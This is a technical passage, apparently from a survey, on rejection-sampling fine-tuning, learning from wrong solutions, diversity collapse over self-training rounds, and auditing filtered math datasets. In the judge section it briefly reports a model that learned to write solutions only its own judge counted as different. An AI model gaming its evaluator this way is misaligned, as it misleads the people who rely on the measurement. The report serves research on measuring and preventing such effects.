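Chandra and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write itself. If so, rewording correct human solutions should also help. Training on Gemma 27B's paraphrases of the human-written MATH solutions, instead of the originals, raised accuracy from 17% to 20% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 30% to 37% for the 9-billion-parameter one. For the larger model, the paraphrases worked better than even the correct model-written solutions.

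Closeness to the model's own writing can help explain why model-written solutions work better as training data than human-written ones, but it doesn't explain the differences between model-written sets. At the start of training, the smaller Gemma model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) was 0.57 on correct solutions, 0.59 on thoroughly flawed ones and 0.86 on human-written ones. The flawed set was therefore almost as close to the model's own writing as the correct set, but training on it led to 8% accuracy, compared with 23% for the correct set.

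#### Working habits

Yu and colleagues argue that distillation mainly teaches habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and carrying an argument through many steps. A solution can demonstrate these habits even if it contains a wrong fact. If so, a model should improve even on problems for which it saw only wrong solutions. Qwen3-4B solved 13.1% of its training problems before fine-tuning, 34.6% after training on wrong solutions and 36.4% after training on correct ones. Training on problems that a model could already solve also improved it, which fits the same explanation.

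The evidence is weaker for checking and backtracking. The solutions in the main comparison averaged 1,337 tokens, and the teacher wrote them with its thinking mode turned off. Words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" and "alternatively", were typical of a different set of solutions, which averaged 9,062 tokens. Yu and colleagues used that set to compare training objectives.

#### Correct solutions labelled as wrong

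Some of the benefit of learning from rejected solutions may come from solutions that were correct all along. An earlier reinforcement learning experiment rewarded a model for matching supposedly wrong answers, and the model improved almost as much as one trained on right answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that some of those supposedly wrong answers were correct.

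Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used a program and GPT-5 to compare these with the supposedly wrong answers. They removed 16.4% of the data. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the rest, it was 8 to 10 points less accurate than when trained on correct answers, and no more accurate than when rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Given several attempts, it also solved fewer problems than before training.

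Mislabelling could also have affected the results of Tian and colleagues. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors in 3,660 mathematics solutions that had been marked wrong, and it put 2,599 of them (71%) in a category called "evaluation system". If that category means the grading was at fault, most of these solutions were correct.

Wrongly rejected correct solutions are a less likely explanation for the results of Yu and colleagues, who used Math-Verify. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Math-Verify rejected about 7% of correct mathematics answers on average. At that rate, about 1,700 of the 25,778 rejected solutions (6.5%) would be correct. A model could still learn a fair amount from 1,700 correct solutions.

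#### An experiment to separate the explanations

A suitable experiment would start with correct and wrong solutions to the same problems, written by the same model and similar in length. Researchers would then change one feature of the wrong solutions at a time and train a new model after each change.

| Change to the wrong solutions | If closeness matters | If checking and backtracking matter | If mislabelling matters |
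|---|---|---|---|
| Remove any that are really correct | Little change | Little change | Benefit falls |
| Reword them in an unfamiliar style | Benefit falls | Little change | Little change |
| Delete checks and changes of approach | Little change | Benefit falls | Little change |

More than one explanation may be right, in which case several of the changes would reduce the benefit. The procedure Zhu and Kang used would work for the first change. For the second, a model from another family could do the rewording, as long as it left the mistakes in place.

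### Keeping a sound opening

A developer can also cut a wrong solution at the point where it goes wrong and train on what comes before. Ni, Inala and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions*, did this with models that solved mathematics problems by writing short Python programs. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the program and record the values of all its variables after each line.
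2. Compare these values with those recorded for solutions already known to be sound.
3. Keep the longest opening that ends with exactly the same set of values as some point in a known solution.
4. Train on that opening without a marker for the end of the text, so that the model doesn't learn to stop there.
5. In later sampling, sometimes start from a stored opening and let the model finish it.

For the ticket problem, suppose a known solution calculates the child's fare, 12, and then the adults' total, 48. A new program calculates 48 first and 12 second, then adds them to get 60. After two lines, both programs hold the same values, so the method keeps the new program's first two lines and drops the third.

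Training a model of 2.7 billion parameters with the full method, instead of on one reference solution per problem, raised pass@100 on GSM8K from 35.5% to 44.5%. On MathQA, another set of word problems, pass@80 rose from 27.6% to 36.2%. Part of these gains came from complete correct solutions that the model found itself. Adding the openings contributed about 3 points on GSM8K. Pass@1 did not improve. Ni and colleagues expected this, because learning several solutions to a problem mainly makes a model's attempts more varied. Of 100 samples per problem, 30.5% were distinct, compared with 20.8% after ordinary training.

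Matching values exactly favours methods the developer already has. Solution B to the ticket problem counts the family as 3.5 adults, a number that doesn't appear in the standard solution. Exact matching would discard an unfinished attempt at B unless the model had already completed B successfully.

Solutions in prose have no variables to compare, so a developer can instead have the model continue several times from the end of each step and cut the solution where those continuations stop reaching the correct answer. This takes many more samples, but it can keep the opening steps of any method the model can finish.

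### Joining failed and successful attempts

TrajFusion, the method that Deng and colleagues propose, keeps failed attempts whole and places a correct solution after them. It builds each training example as follows:

1. Sample 16 solutions to a problem and check their answers. Drop the problem if none is correct.
2. Calculate the error rate *r*, which is the share of wrong solutions, and count the number of different wrong answers, *u*.
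3. Use these to set *k*, the number of failed attempts to include.
4. Group the wrong solutions by final answer, start with the most common answers, and take the shortest solution from each group.
5. Write out the chosen attempts one after another, with a short remark after each that something is wrong, and finish with a correct solution.

Apart from rounding to a whole number, the rule for the third step is

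$$k=\min(k_{\max},\;\alpha\,r\,u)$$

where α is a setting and *k*_max is a fixed limit. Suppose α is 2 and half of the samples are wrong. If they give three different answers, the example includes three failed attempts. If they all give 120, it includes one. A problem with no wrong samples produces an ordinary RFT example.

Deng and colleagues compared TrajFusion with RFT on the same problems and correct solutions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

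| Model trained | Training examples | RFT | TrajFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15,000 | 27.9% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100,000 | 38.8% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 15,000 | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 100,000 | 50.2% | 52.3% |

The joined examples are longer, so the models also trained on more text. A fairer comparison would give RFT an equal amount of text, for example by adding more correct solutions for each problem.

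Another test gives better evidence that the content of the failed attempts matters. Attempts with different wrong answers gave 43.2% on MATH, compared with 40.7% for attempts that repeated the most common wrong answer, with the same average number of failed attempts per example. Raising the limit from one failed attempt to four also helped, but raising it to six did not help further.

TrajFusion trains the model on every token, including the mistakes, though a developer could exclude the failed attempts from the training objective, as with the slip in Solution E. TrajFusion doesn't restore missing hard problems, because it needs at least one correct solution to each. The correct solution at the end determines which method the model learns, so always choosing a solution that uses a common method would leave unusual methods as rare as before.

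### Lowering the probability of wrong solutions

Reinforcement Distillation (REDI), by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, uses wrong solutions as examples of what to avoid. The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions. The second stage uses pairs that consist of a correct solution *y*⁺ and a wrong solution *y*⁻ to the same problem, and minimises

$$-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{|y^+|}+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{|y^-|}$$

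where |*y*| is the number of tokens in a solution. The first term raises the probability of the correct solution and the second lowers that of the wrong one. Here α sets the strength of the second term. If α is 0, the wrong solutions have no effect.

Giving both terms equal weight can make training collapse. Correct and wrong solutions to the same problem have a lot in common, so lowering the probability of one can also lower that of the other. At a high learning rate with α set to 1, the probabilities of both fell sharply and accuracy dropped. Reducing α to 0.8 kept training stable at the same learning rate, while values of 0.5 and 0.2 gave lower peak accuracy.

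Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 78,000 correct solutions and 53,000 pairs from a public dataset. After three passes through the correct solutions, the model averaged 41.9% on five benchmarks. REDI raised this to 48.3%, and DPO to 47.2%. However, two more passes of ordinary fine-tuning would have produced much of this gain, since a model trained for five passes reached 45.8%. Starting from the five-pass model, REDI reached 49.5%, adding 3.7 points when ordinary fine-tuning had nearly stopped helping.

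REDI mostly preserved the model's ability to solve a problem in at least one of several attempts. When REDI started from the stronger model, pass@16 rose from 56.7% to 66.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difference of three problems, and from 86.7% to 90.4% on AMC23. It fell slightly on MATH-500, from 95.6% to 95.0%.

REDI makes false rejections more harmful because, like GRPO, it trains the model away from rejected solutions. Xu and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if both Math-Verify and a language-model judge accepted it. This keeps more wrong solutions out of the correct set, but it also labels more correct solutions as wrong.

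The harm is greatest if the check rejects one method more often than another. In the earlier example, the check wrongly rejected 5% of common solutions and 50% of unusual ones. If accepted and rejected solutions were equally likely to enter the pairs, a common solution would have a net weight of 0.95 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.91, and an unusual one would have 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1. Under RFT, the weights would be 0.95 and 0.5. A developer should therefore recheck the rejected solutions before the second stage and use only those that every check marks as wrong. If the checks disagree on a solution, it is safer to leave it out of both sets.

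## Fine-tuning and repeating the rounds without narrowing the model

Even if a rare method passes the filter, fine-tuning can make it rarer. How much rarer depends on whether the developer trains the model on a fixed set of samples or keeps drawing new ones.

### How a common path pulls ahead

A very small model shows the mechanism. For a single problem, each reasoning path *i* has a number *z_i*, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

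$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the check is perfect and the model trains on accepted samples drawn from its current distribution. The expected gradient for path *i*'s logit is

$$p_i\,(c_i-A)$$

where *c_i* is 1 for a correct path and 0 for a wrong one, and *A* is the acceptance rate. A correct path's logit therefore rises in proportion to the path's current probability.

In the earlier example, the model uses a common method in 58% of its samples and an unusual one in 2%, and gets the other 40% wrong. A step of size 1 raises the common method's logit by 0.58 × 0.4 = 0.232 and the unusual method's by only 0.008. The odds of the common method over the unusual one depend on the difference between their logits, so they rise from 29:1 to about 36:1. Both methods are always right, so the common one gains only because the model samples it more often.

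If the developer redraws the samples after every step, the gap keeps growing. With a fixed dataset, the gradient is instead

$$p_i^{\text{old}}c_i-A^{\text{old}}p_i$$

where the old values come from the model that wrote the samples. This gradient reaches zero when each correct path's probability equals its share of the accepted solutions, which puts the odds back at 29 to 1. The next table treats all wrong solutions as one path and follows the odds as accuracy rises.

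| Accuracy | Odds, fixed dataset | Odds, redrawing after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (start) | 29 to 1 | 29 to 1 |
| 90% | 64 to 1 | 70 to 1 |
| 99% | about 40 to 1 | 230 to 1 |
| Limit | 29 to 1 | No upper limit |

At 90% accuracy, the two procedures have narrowed the model almost equally. With the fixed dataset, the common path moves towards its target first and the unusual one catches up slowly. The odds of the common path over the unusual one peak at about 78 to 1 after about 20 steps and are still near 40 to 1 after 140. A developer who stops early can therefore end up with a model narrower than its training data. A real network shares its parameters among all paths and problems, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

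Training for longer does not reliably prevent narrowing, because a model that matches the data perfectly will write only one solution to a problem if the dataset contains only one. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model at different points in supervised fine-tuning. As training went on, the model produced fewer different answers and sequences of calculations, until it put most of its probability on a single path. To counter this, the paper averages the weights of an early and a late copy of the model.

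### How small losses add up over several rounds

Extra rounds would leave the odds at 29 to 1 if the check were perfect, samples were unlimited and training ran to convergence. But any bias in the sampling or the check recurs in every round. The next table assumes the model matches each round's data exactly. Its second row uses the earlier check that accepts 95% of common solutions and 50% of unusual ones. Its third row assumes a single token decides the method.

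| Procedure | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check, temperature 1 | 29 to 1 | 29 to 1 | 29 to 1 |
| Uneven check, temperature 1 | 55 to 1 | 105 to 1 | 199 to 1 |
| Perfect check, temperature 0.7 | 123 to 1 | 965 to 1 | about 18,000 to 1 |

A temperature of 0.7 may be harmless in a single round, but it is a poor default for a loop.

Chance also removes rare methods. Suppose the model now solves the problem every time, uses the unusual method in one solution out of 30, and trains in each round on 16 new solutions. If none of the 16 uses the unusual method, the model loses it permanently. The probability that this has happened is 58% after one round, 71% after two and 97% in the long run. In the remaining 3% of cases, the unusual method displaces the common one. On average, the probability that two solutions use different methods falls by one-sixteenth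 per round, so a larger sample slows the loss but doesn't stop it. In practice, a method that works on many problems can disappear from the solutions to some and survive in the solutions to others.

### A proof that rare paths can vanish

Bu and colleagues prove a stronger result for their model of reasoning as a path through a tree. It rests on four premises:

- **Likely and unlikely steps:** Each state leads to a few likely next steps, with probabilities of about 1/*M*, and to others that are far less likely. A path is rare if it contains at least one unlikely step.
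- **Shared starting points:** All questions of one type start from the same state, and the model chooses each step from its current state alone.
- **Common paths succeed more often:** The probability that a suitable path solves a random question of its type is proportional to how often the starting model takes that path.
- **Ideal training:** The model has a separate logit for every step, and training follows the exact expected gradient, without sampling noise.

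Under these premises, enough training pushes the probability of every rare path below any chosen threshold. The model then almost always fails on questions that only rare paths can solve. The theorem covers PPO, GRPO without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient algorithm) and a version of RFT.

In the tree model, a rare path's logit falls because the path is assumed to succeed less often than average. This result is harsher than in the softmax example, where both methods always worked and the unusual one's logit rose slowly.

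The shared starting point matters just as much, because it prevents the model from comparing digits for 3.9 > 3.11 while calculating for 0.8 + 3.1 > 2.11 + 1.0. A language model receives the numbers as input and can learn to tell these questions apart. The theorem therefore shows that the drift can run to completion, but not that it will in a real model.

#### The theorem's version of RFT

Ordinary RFT draws its samples first and then treats them as fixed text. Bu and colleagues instead write the objective as an average over samples from the model in training, and differentiate through that sampling distribution as well. This multiplies each step's contribution to the gradient by

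$$1+\log p$$

where *p* is the step's probability. In ordinary RFT, the factor is 1.

The factor is negative whenever *p* is below about 37%, so this objective can lower the probability of a correct but uncommon step. In the softmax example, it lowers the unusual method's logit by 0.062, whereas ordinary RFT raises it by 0.008. A model that never answers correctly also gets the objective's highest possible value, zero, because log probabilities are never positive.

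This part of the theorem therefore doesn't describe ordinary RFT. The part about REINFORCE applies to RFT that draws new samples after every update, because the two methods have the same expected gradient. Neither part applies when a single round trains the model to convergence on a fixed dataset.

#### Skipping easy problems and staying close to the starting model

Bu and colleagues prove that two remedies protect rare paths in their model. One is to skip questions the model already solves reliably, which in practice means dropping problems whose samples are all correct. Once the model has learned the common paths, the remaining questions need rare ones.

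The other is a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model. The best distribution under this penalty is the starting model's, with each step's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the step's advantage. A stronger penalty brings these factors closer to 1, so rare steps keep more of their original probability.

They also simulated a tree with four layers of two states each. The table shows what the trained models produced on the target task.

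| Training method | Common valid paths | Rare valid paths | Invalid paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% |
| REINFORCE | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Their version of RFT | 95.2% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Skipping easy questions | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% |

Both remedies kept the odds of common to rare paths near their original 2.7 to 1, while the RFT version raised them to 41 to 1. But about a third of the paths were still invalid with either remedy, so keeping the variety meant accepting much lower accuracy.

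Losing these paths made little difference on the target task, where every method had a pass@30 between 65% and 73%, but it hurt performance on a second task that the models had not trained on. Pass@30 on that task fell from 95% to between 35% and 48% under REINFORCE, PPO and the RFT version, and stayed at 95% with both remedies.

In RFT, dropping easy problems would not change the relative odds of the methods on the problems that remain. It helps only if harder problems need the rare methods. The proof also does not guarantee that skipping easy problems protects other tasks, although skipping them did in the simulation.

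### What happens to trained language models

*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) compared RFT with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The training set was 1,500 GSM8K problems that the model solved in one to seven of eight attempts. The paper's RFT kept only the shortest correct solution to each problem, and a second version added a KL penalty. The last column shows what share of the three-word sequences in the correct solutions were distinct.

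| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 57.1% | 97.2% | 51.2% |
| RFT with KL penalty | 57.4% | 96.7% | 50.9% |
| GRPO | 63.4% | 96.9% | 43.6% |

RFT increased the variety of the model's output and GRPO reduced it, but pass@32 was almost the same for both. Pass@*k* depends only on how often a model is right, so two models can score the same even if one uses five methods and the other uses only one.

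RFT also lowered the model's pass@1 on GSM8K by one to two points. On 100 hard MATH problems, both RFT versions scored 3 to 3.5 points below the starting model with one, two or four attempts, while GRPO showed no reliable difference. The KL penalty had little visible effect. Keeping the shortest solution may have caused the drop, since it favours brief answers, so other forms of RFT may not have the same effect.

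The increase in variety could also be mostly in wording. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed models through three stages of post-training. A measure of variety in wording stayed stable or rose, while the effective number of different meanings among 16 samples fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On GSM8K, the final number was 1.3. Rath and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether RFT preserved different methods.

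Not every study finds a loss. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that pass@5 and pass@10 mostly improved along with pass@1. But ten attempts are too few to reveal the loss of a solution that appeared once in a hundred samples.

#### Results over successive rounds

Most of the improvement from self-training comes early. In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026), pass@1 often rose more slowly after the second round and levelled off well below 100%. Using more problems or more samples per problem improved the results.

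Further rounds can also do harm. *Better, Faster* (2026) ran five rounds of STaR and of ReST-EM, the method from *Beyond Human Data*, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions. With both methods, accuracy rose at first and then fell. With *Better, Faster*'s own method, which collects more hard examples, accuracy kept rising, though by less each round. This supports the paper's suggestion that STaR and ReST-EM overfitted to easy examples.

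*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that process images and text. After one round, a model trained with 16 samples per problem scored 3.89 points higher than one trained with 4, but after five rounds it scored 0.39 points lower. Over those rounds, the self-generated data came to include fewer hard problems and shorter solutions. Harder problems had longer solutions in the first round, but by the fifth, the hardest problems had the shortest solutions, averaging 136 tokens. Extra samples seem to stop helping after a few rounds if they mostly add solutions to easy problems.

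Few studies report pass@*k* after each round. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) does so for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model solving logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie. The model judged its own solutions and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected ones with DPO. Over three rounds, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, 43.3% and then 44.1%, while pass@32 stayed nearly flat. The model became more reliable without solving many new puzzles, as one would expect from self-training.

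Errors in the model's own judgments contributed to the plateau, along with lost variety. When Qi and colleagues used the true answers in the second round instead, accuracy reached 53.2%. The experiment used DPO, and RFT might affect pass@32 differently.

### Keeping older samples and restarting from the base model

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that one version of Meta's model got worse at composing rhymes after training only on samples from the version before it. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to later rounds. It reported that this fixed the problem but gave no figures.

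Mixing in older samples limits the skew. With the uneven check from the table above, five rounds without older samples raise the odds to about 720 to 1. If half of every round's data consists of accepted samples from the original model, the odds level off at about 81 to 1. Some skew remains because the original samples went through the same faulty check. Keeping old solutions also ensures that a rare method found once stays in the dataset.

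ReST-EM caps solutions at ten per problem and fine-tunes the base model afresh in every round. Restarting discards parameter changes from earlier rounds, including any loss of skills that the training data doesn't cover. But the new samples still come from the latest model, so a method that has disappeared from its output will also be missing from the next dataset. Restarting therefore works best when older samples are also kept.

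With either remedy, extra rounds eventually stop helping. STaR and ReST-EM, as originally published, restart from the original model, yet the performance of both declined in the medical experiment. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite formal proofs, mixes older examples into each round of preference training. Most of its gains came in the first two or three rounds, and performance then levelled off or fell. It is sensible to save the model after each round and stop once the gains end.

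Developers can combine these remedies with changes to the data, such as Gurung and colleagues' planning prompts or a training target that rotates among methods.

### Changing the training objective

The training objective can also push a model back towards methods it has started to use less often. Kruszewski and colleagues train the model to match the filtered distribution, which keeps the original odds between correct solutions. A model can rarely match this target exactly, so the result depends on which errors the objective penalises most.

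The forward KL divergence heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to a correct solution. The reverse KL divergence penalises it for giving probability to wrong solutions, but penalises it less for leaving out some correct ones. Kruszewski and colleagues show that RFT minimises the forward version using a fixed pool of samples from the starting model. Common reinforcement learning methods are closer to the reverse version.

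Their method, α-DPG, covers the range between the two with a setting called α. It draws new samples throughout training and weights each correct one by

$$\left(\frac{\text{target probability}}{\text{current probability}}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

If a solution's probability has fallen to a tenth of its target, its weight is 10 when α is 0, but only 1.26 when α is 0.9. Near α = 1, every correct solution has almost the same weight, as in REINFORCE, so the weighting no longer restores the probability of solutions that have fallen below their targets.

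Computing the target probability requires the starting model's probability for each solution and that model's acceptance rate on the problem. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated the acceptance rate from the four samples they were already drawing for each problem. Using 128 samples from the starting model instead brought no clear benefit.

The table gives more results from the experiment with 200 Lean theorems. The second column is the weight of a correct solution whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its target.

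| Training method | Weight | Proved in one attempt | Proved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| α = 0 | 10 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 5.6 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.75 | 1.8 | 64.8% | 86.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 1.26 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 1.00 | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| GRPO variant | – | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO variant with strong KL penalty | – | 60.7% | 87.0% |

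Raising α improved the success rate for one attempt but eventually reduced the number of theorems the model could prove at all. The model's choice of lemmas also became less varied, with entropy falling from 4.14 for the starting model to 3.87 with α at 0.25 and 2.60 with the GRPO variant. On one problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times.

Setting α to 0.96 appears to give nearly the best results for both single and repeated attempts. The model proved 69.6% of theorems in one attempt and 86.0% in 256. But at 0.97, it proved only 81.5% in 256 attempts. Such a sharp drop between neighbouring settings suggests that chance played a part, so the broad trade-off is more credible than the result at any single value.

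The strong KL penalty produced results similar to those of a low α, so a developer who already uses GRPO can get much of the benefit without a new method. α-DPG makes the balance easier to adjust, but at low values of α, a few neglected solutions can receive very large weights, and training becomes unstable unless the developer caps the weights. Kruszewski and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of task.

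#### Optimising for several attempts

Another option is to maximise pass@*k* directly. For a problem with success rate *p*, this multiplies the ordinary gradient by

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With *k* = 16, the factor is about 14 when *p* is 0.01 and practically zero when *p* is 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems and does little to maintain performance on easy ones. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that an update can raise pass@*k* while lowering pass@1 if the changes that help hard problems hurt easier ones.

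In the Lean experiment, training for pass@*k* raised the success rate only slightly, to 87.5% with 256 attempts and 55.9% with one. Low values of α did better on both measures. Like equal weighting, the pass@*k* objective treats all correct solutions to a problem the same, so a rare method gets no extra weight on problems that a common one already solves.

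## Auditing a filtered dataset for what it has lost

A filtered dataset does not show what the filter removed. To audit one, a developer also needs the full list of problems, the rejected samples and the model from before training. The audit has five steps:

1. Tabulate the acceptance rate and coverage by difficulty, topic, answer type and solution length.
2. Read a random sample of rejected solutions and count the correct ones.
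3. Read accepted solutions to the hardest problems and count those with flawed reasoning.
4. Count the solution methods per problem before and after filtering.
5. Compare the model's pass@1 and pass@k before and after training.

The auditor should break down coverage by difficulty, because an overall average can hide gaps among the hardest problems. MetaMathQA covered 82.8% of MATH problems overall but only about half of those at the hardest level. Difficulty labels should come from people or from a separate set of samples with carefully checked answers. If the auditor instead sorts problems by the filter's own acceptance rates, a problem will look hard whenever the filter keeps rejecting correct solutions to it.

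Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so the auditor should also compare solution lengths within the same difficulty level. The auditor should separately count the samples that reached the length limit before the final answer.

### A worked audit of rejected solutions

Suppose a developer draws 16 samples for each of 625 problems, and the answer check accepts 4,000 of the 10,000. The auditor reads 200 of the 6,000 rejected solutions, chosen at random, and finds that 24 are correct. That is 12%, so the filter probably discarded about 720 correct solutions. The 95% margin of error is

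$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times0.88}{200}}\approx 4.5\text{ points}$$

which gives a range of roughly 450 to 990.

The false rejection rate is the share of all correct solutions that the filter discarded. If every accepted solution is correct, there were 4,720 correct solutions, and the rate is 720/4,720, or about 15%. If 5% of the accepted solutions were wrong, the rate would be about 16%, so the assumption matters little here.

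The loss is much larger than average for problems whose reference answers are in words. Of the 200 solutions, 27 answer such problems, and 12 of those 27 are correct. Since 27 is too few for a good estimate, the auditor reads 100 of the 800 rejected solutions of this type and finds 45 correct.

| Reference answer | Samples | Accepted | Rejected | Correct but rejected (estimate) | False rejection rate |
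|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In words | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 360 | 64% |
| Any other type | 9,000 | 3,800 | 5,200 | 360 | 9% |
| All | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 720 | 15% |

Problems with answers in words account for 12% of the correct solutions but only 5% of the accepted ones. Published false rejection rates vary widely between subjects, so they cannot replace this measurement.

The auditor should draw the 200 rejected solutions from the whole pool. Reading eight from each of 25 problems would be quicker, but a check that fails on one solution to a problem tends to fail on others to the same problem. With the correlation of 0.53 that Gupta and Joshi cite, 200 solutions chosen this way would be about as informative as 42 independent ones, and the margin of error would more than double.

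A language model can screen a larger sample, but someone should check both the answers it marks correct and those it marks incorrect. Xu and colleagues, for example, manually reviewed only answers that the models had marked correct, so they could not find correct answers that the models had missed.

### Accepted solutions to the hardest problems

In the same example, suppose 500 of the 625 problems have an accepted solution, so coverage is 80%. The auditor reads all 100 accepted solutions to the 70 hardest of those 500 problems and finds 30 with reasoning that does not support the answer. If 22 of the 70 problems have no sound solution, the dataset has usable solutions to at most 478 problems, or 76%.

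A few solutions to easy problems are also worth reading. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model until it answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time. A language-model judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial share of those responses.

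### Counting methods before and after filtering

To count methods before filtering, the auditor needs every correct solution to a few dozen problems, including those the check rejected. Suppose there are 480 samples across 30 problems. The check accepted 255, all correct, and the auditor finds another 45 correct solutions among the rest. Of these 300 correct solutions, 250 use the most common method for their problem, and the check accepted 225 of them. It accepted only 30 of the 50 that use another method. The check therefore wrongly rejected 10% of the solutions that use the most common method and 40% of the others, which raised the ratio between the two groups from 5:1 to 7.5:1.

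Larger sets tend to contain more methods, so a fair comparison uses the same number of solutions before and after filtering. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* uses a measure called cov@N, the expected number of methods among *N* correct solutions. If a problem has *n* correct solutions and *n_i* of them use method *i*, the auditor can estimate it as

$$\text{cov@}N=\sum_i\left[1-\binom{n-n_i}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}\right]$$

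For example, if 8 of 12 correct solutions use one method, 3 use a second and 1 uses a third, a random sample of four contains 2.1 methods on average. If the check rejects the only solution that uses the third method and one of the three that use the second, the average falls to 1.7.

#### How far to trust the judge

The result depends on what counts as a different method. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* counts two solutions as different methods if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup, or viewpoint, such as using coordinates instead of classical geometry. Two people applied this definition to each of 80 pairs of solutions and agreed on 64. The GPT-5.2 judge matched the final human labels on 85% of the pairs. Ten of its 12 mismatches were among the 16 pairs the two people had disagreed on, so the judge is reliable except on borderline cases.

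The count of methods also depends on the judge. For 16 correct solutions from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, GPT-5.2 counted 2.30 methods on average and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge counted 2.03. After reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for variety as measured by the Qwen judge, that judge's count fell by 18%, but GPT-5.2's fell by 38%. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge counted as different.

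An auditor should use the same judge before and after filtering, and that judge should not have helped select the data. Reading a few dozen groups by hand shows whether the judge is separating solutions by method or only by wording.

### Comparing pass@1 and pass@k

The last step is to test the trained model, because RFT can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. In one experiment by Gurung and colleagues, training on four independent samples per problem raised pass@1 on Cobalt's frontier test problems from 0.5% to 0.7%, but lowered pass@64 from 21.9% to 19.8%. The drop is small, but it occurred even though testing on frontier problems tends to favour the trained model.

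An average can also hide losses on particular problems. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. On a set of olympiad problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell only from 69.1% to 68.3%. But on the problems that the starting model could solve, though in less than 10% of attempts, Zhou reports a 39-point drop in pass@256. The size of that drop is uncertain because the paper's counts of lost problems contradict each other.

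The sorting is still useful for RFT if it uses separate samples, as Zhou's did. An auditor might select problems that the starting model solved once in 64 attempts and count them all as solved before training. If the true success rate on each problem is one in 64, the unchanged model will fail to solve about 37% of them in its next 64 attempts.

#### Guessing

Pass@k rewards guessing when a problem has few plausible answers. A model that guesses at random among 30 answers has a pass@64 of 89%. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports that an untrained Qwen model reached 100% on a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers when given 8,192 attempts.

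They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

With *k* = 64, half the weight falls on values of τ below 1.1%, so pass@64 mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds. The random guesser would score zero on Cover@20%, but that measure would also miss a sound method that the model uses once in a hundred attempts, which is what this audit is meant to find. An auditor should therefore report both measures and rely on pass@k mainly for problems whose answers are hard to guess.

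Choosing *k* involves the same trade-off. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, because larger ones give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer. But at *k* = 32, a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts has only a 3% chance of being solved, so losing the ability to solve it hardly changes the score.

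### Requiring sound reasoning as well

Wen and colleagues deal with lucky answers through CoT-Pass@k. CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning, and a solution counts only if a judge also finds that reasoning correct. If *D* of *n* samples have both a correct answer and approved reasoning, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}k=1-\binom{n-D}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose four of 16 samples have the right answer but only one of them has sound reasoning. Pass@4 is 73%, while CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

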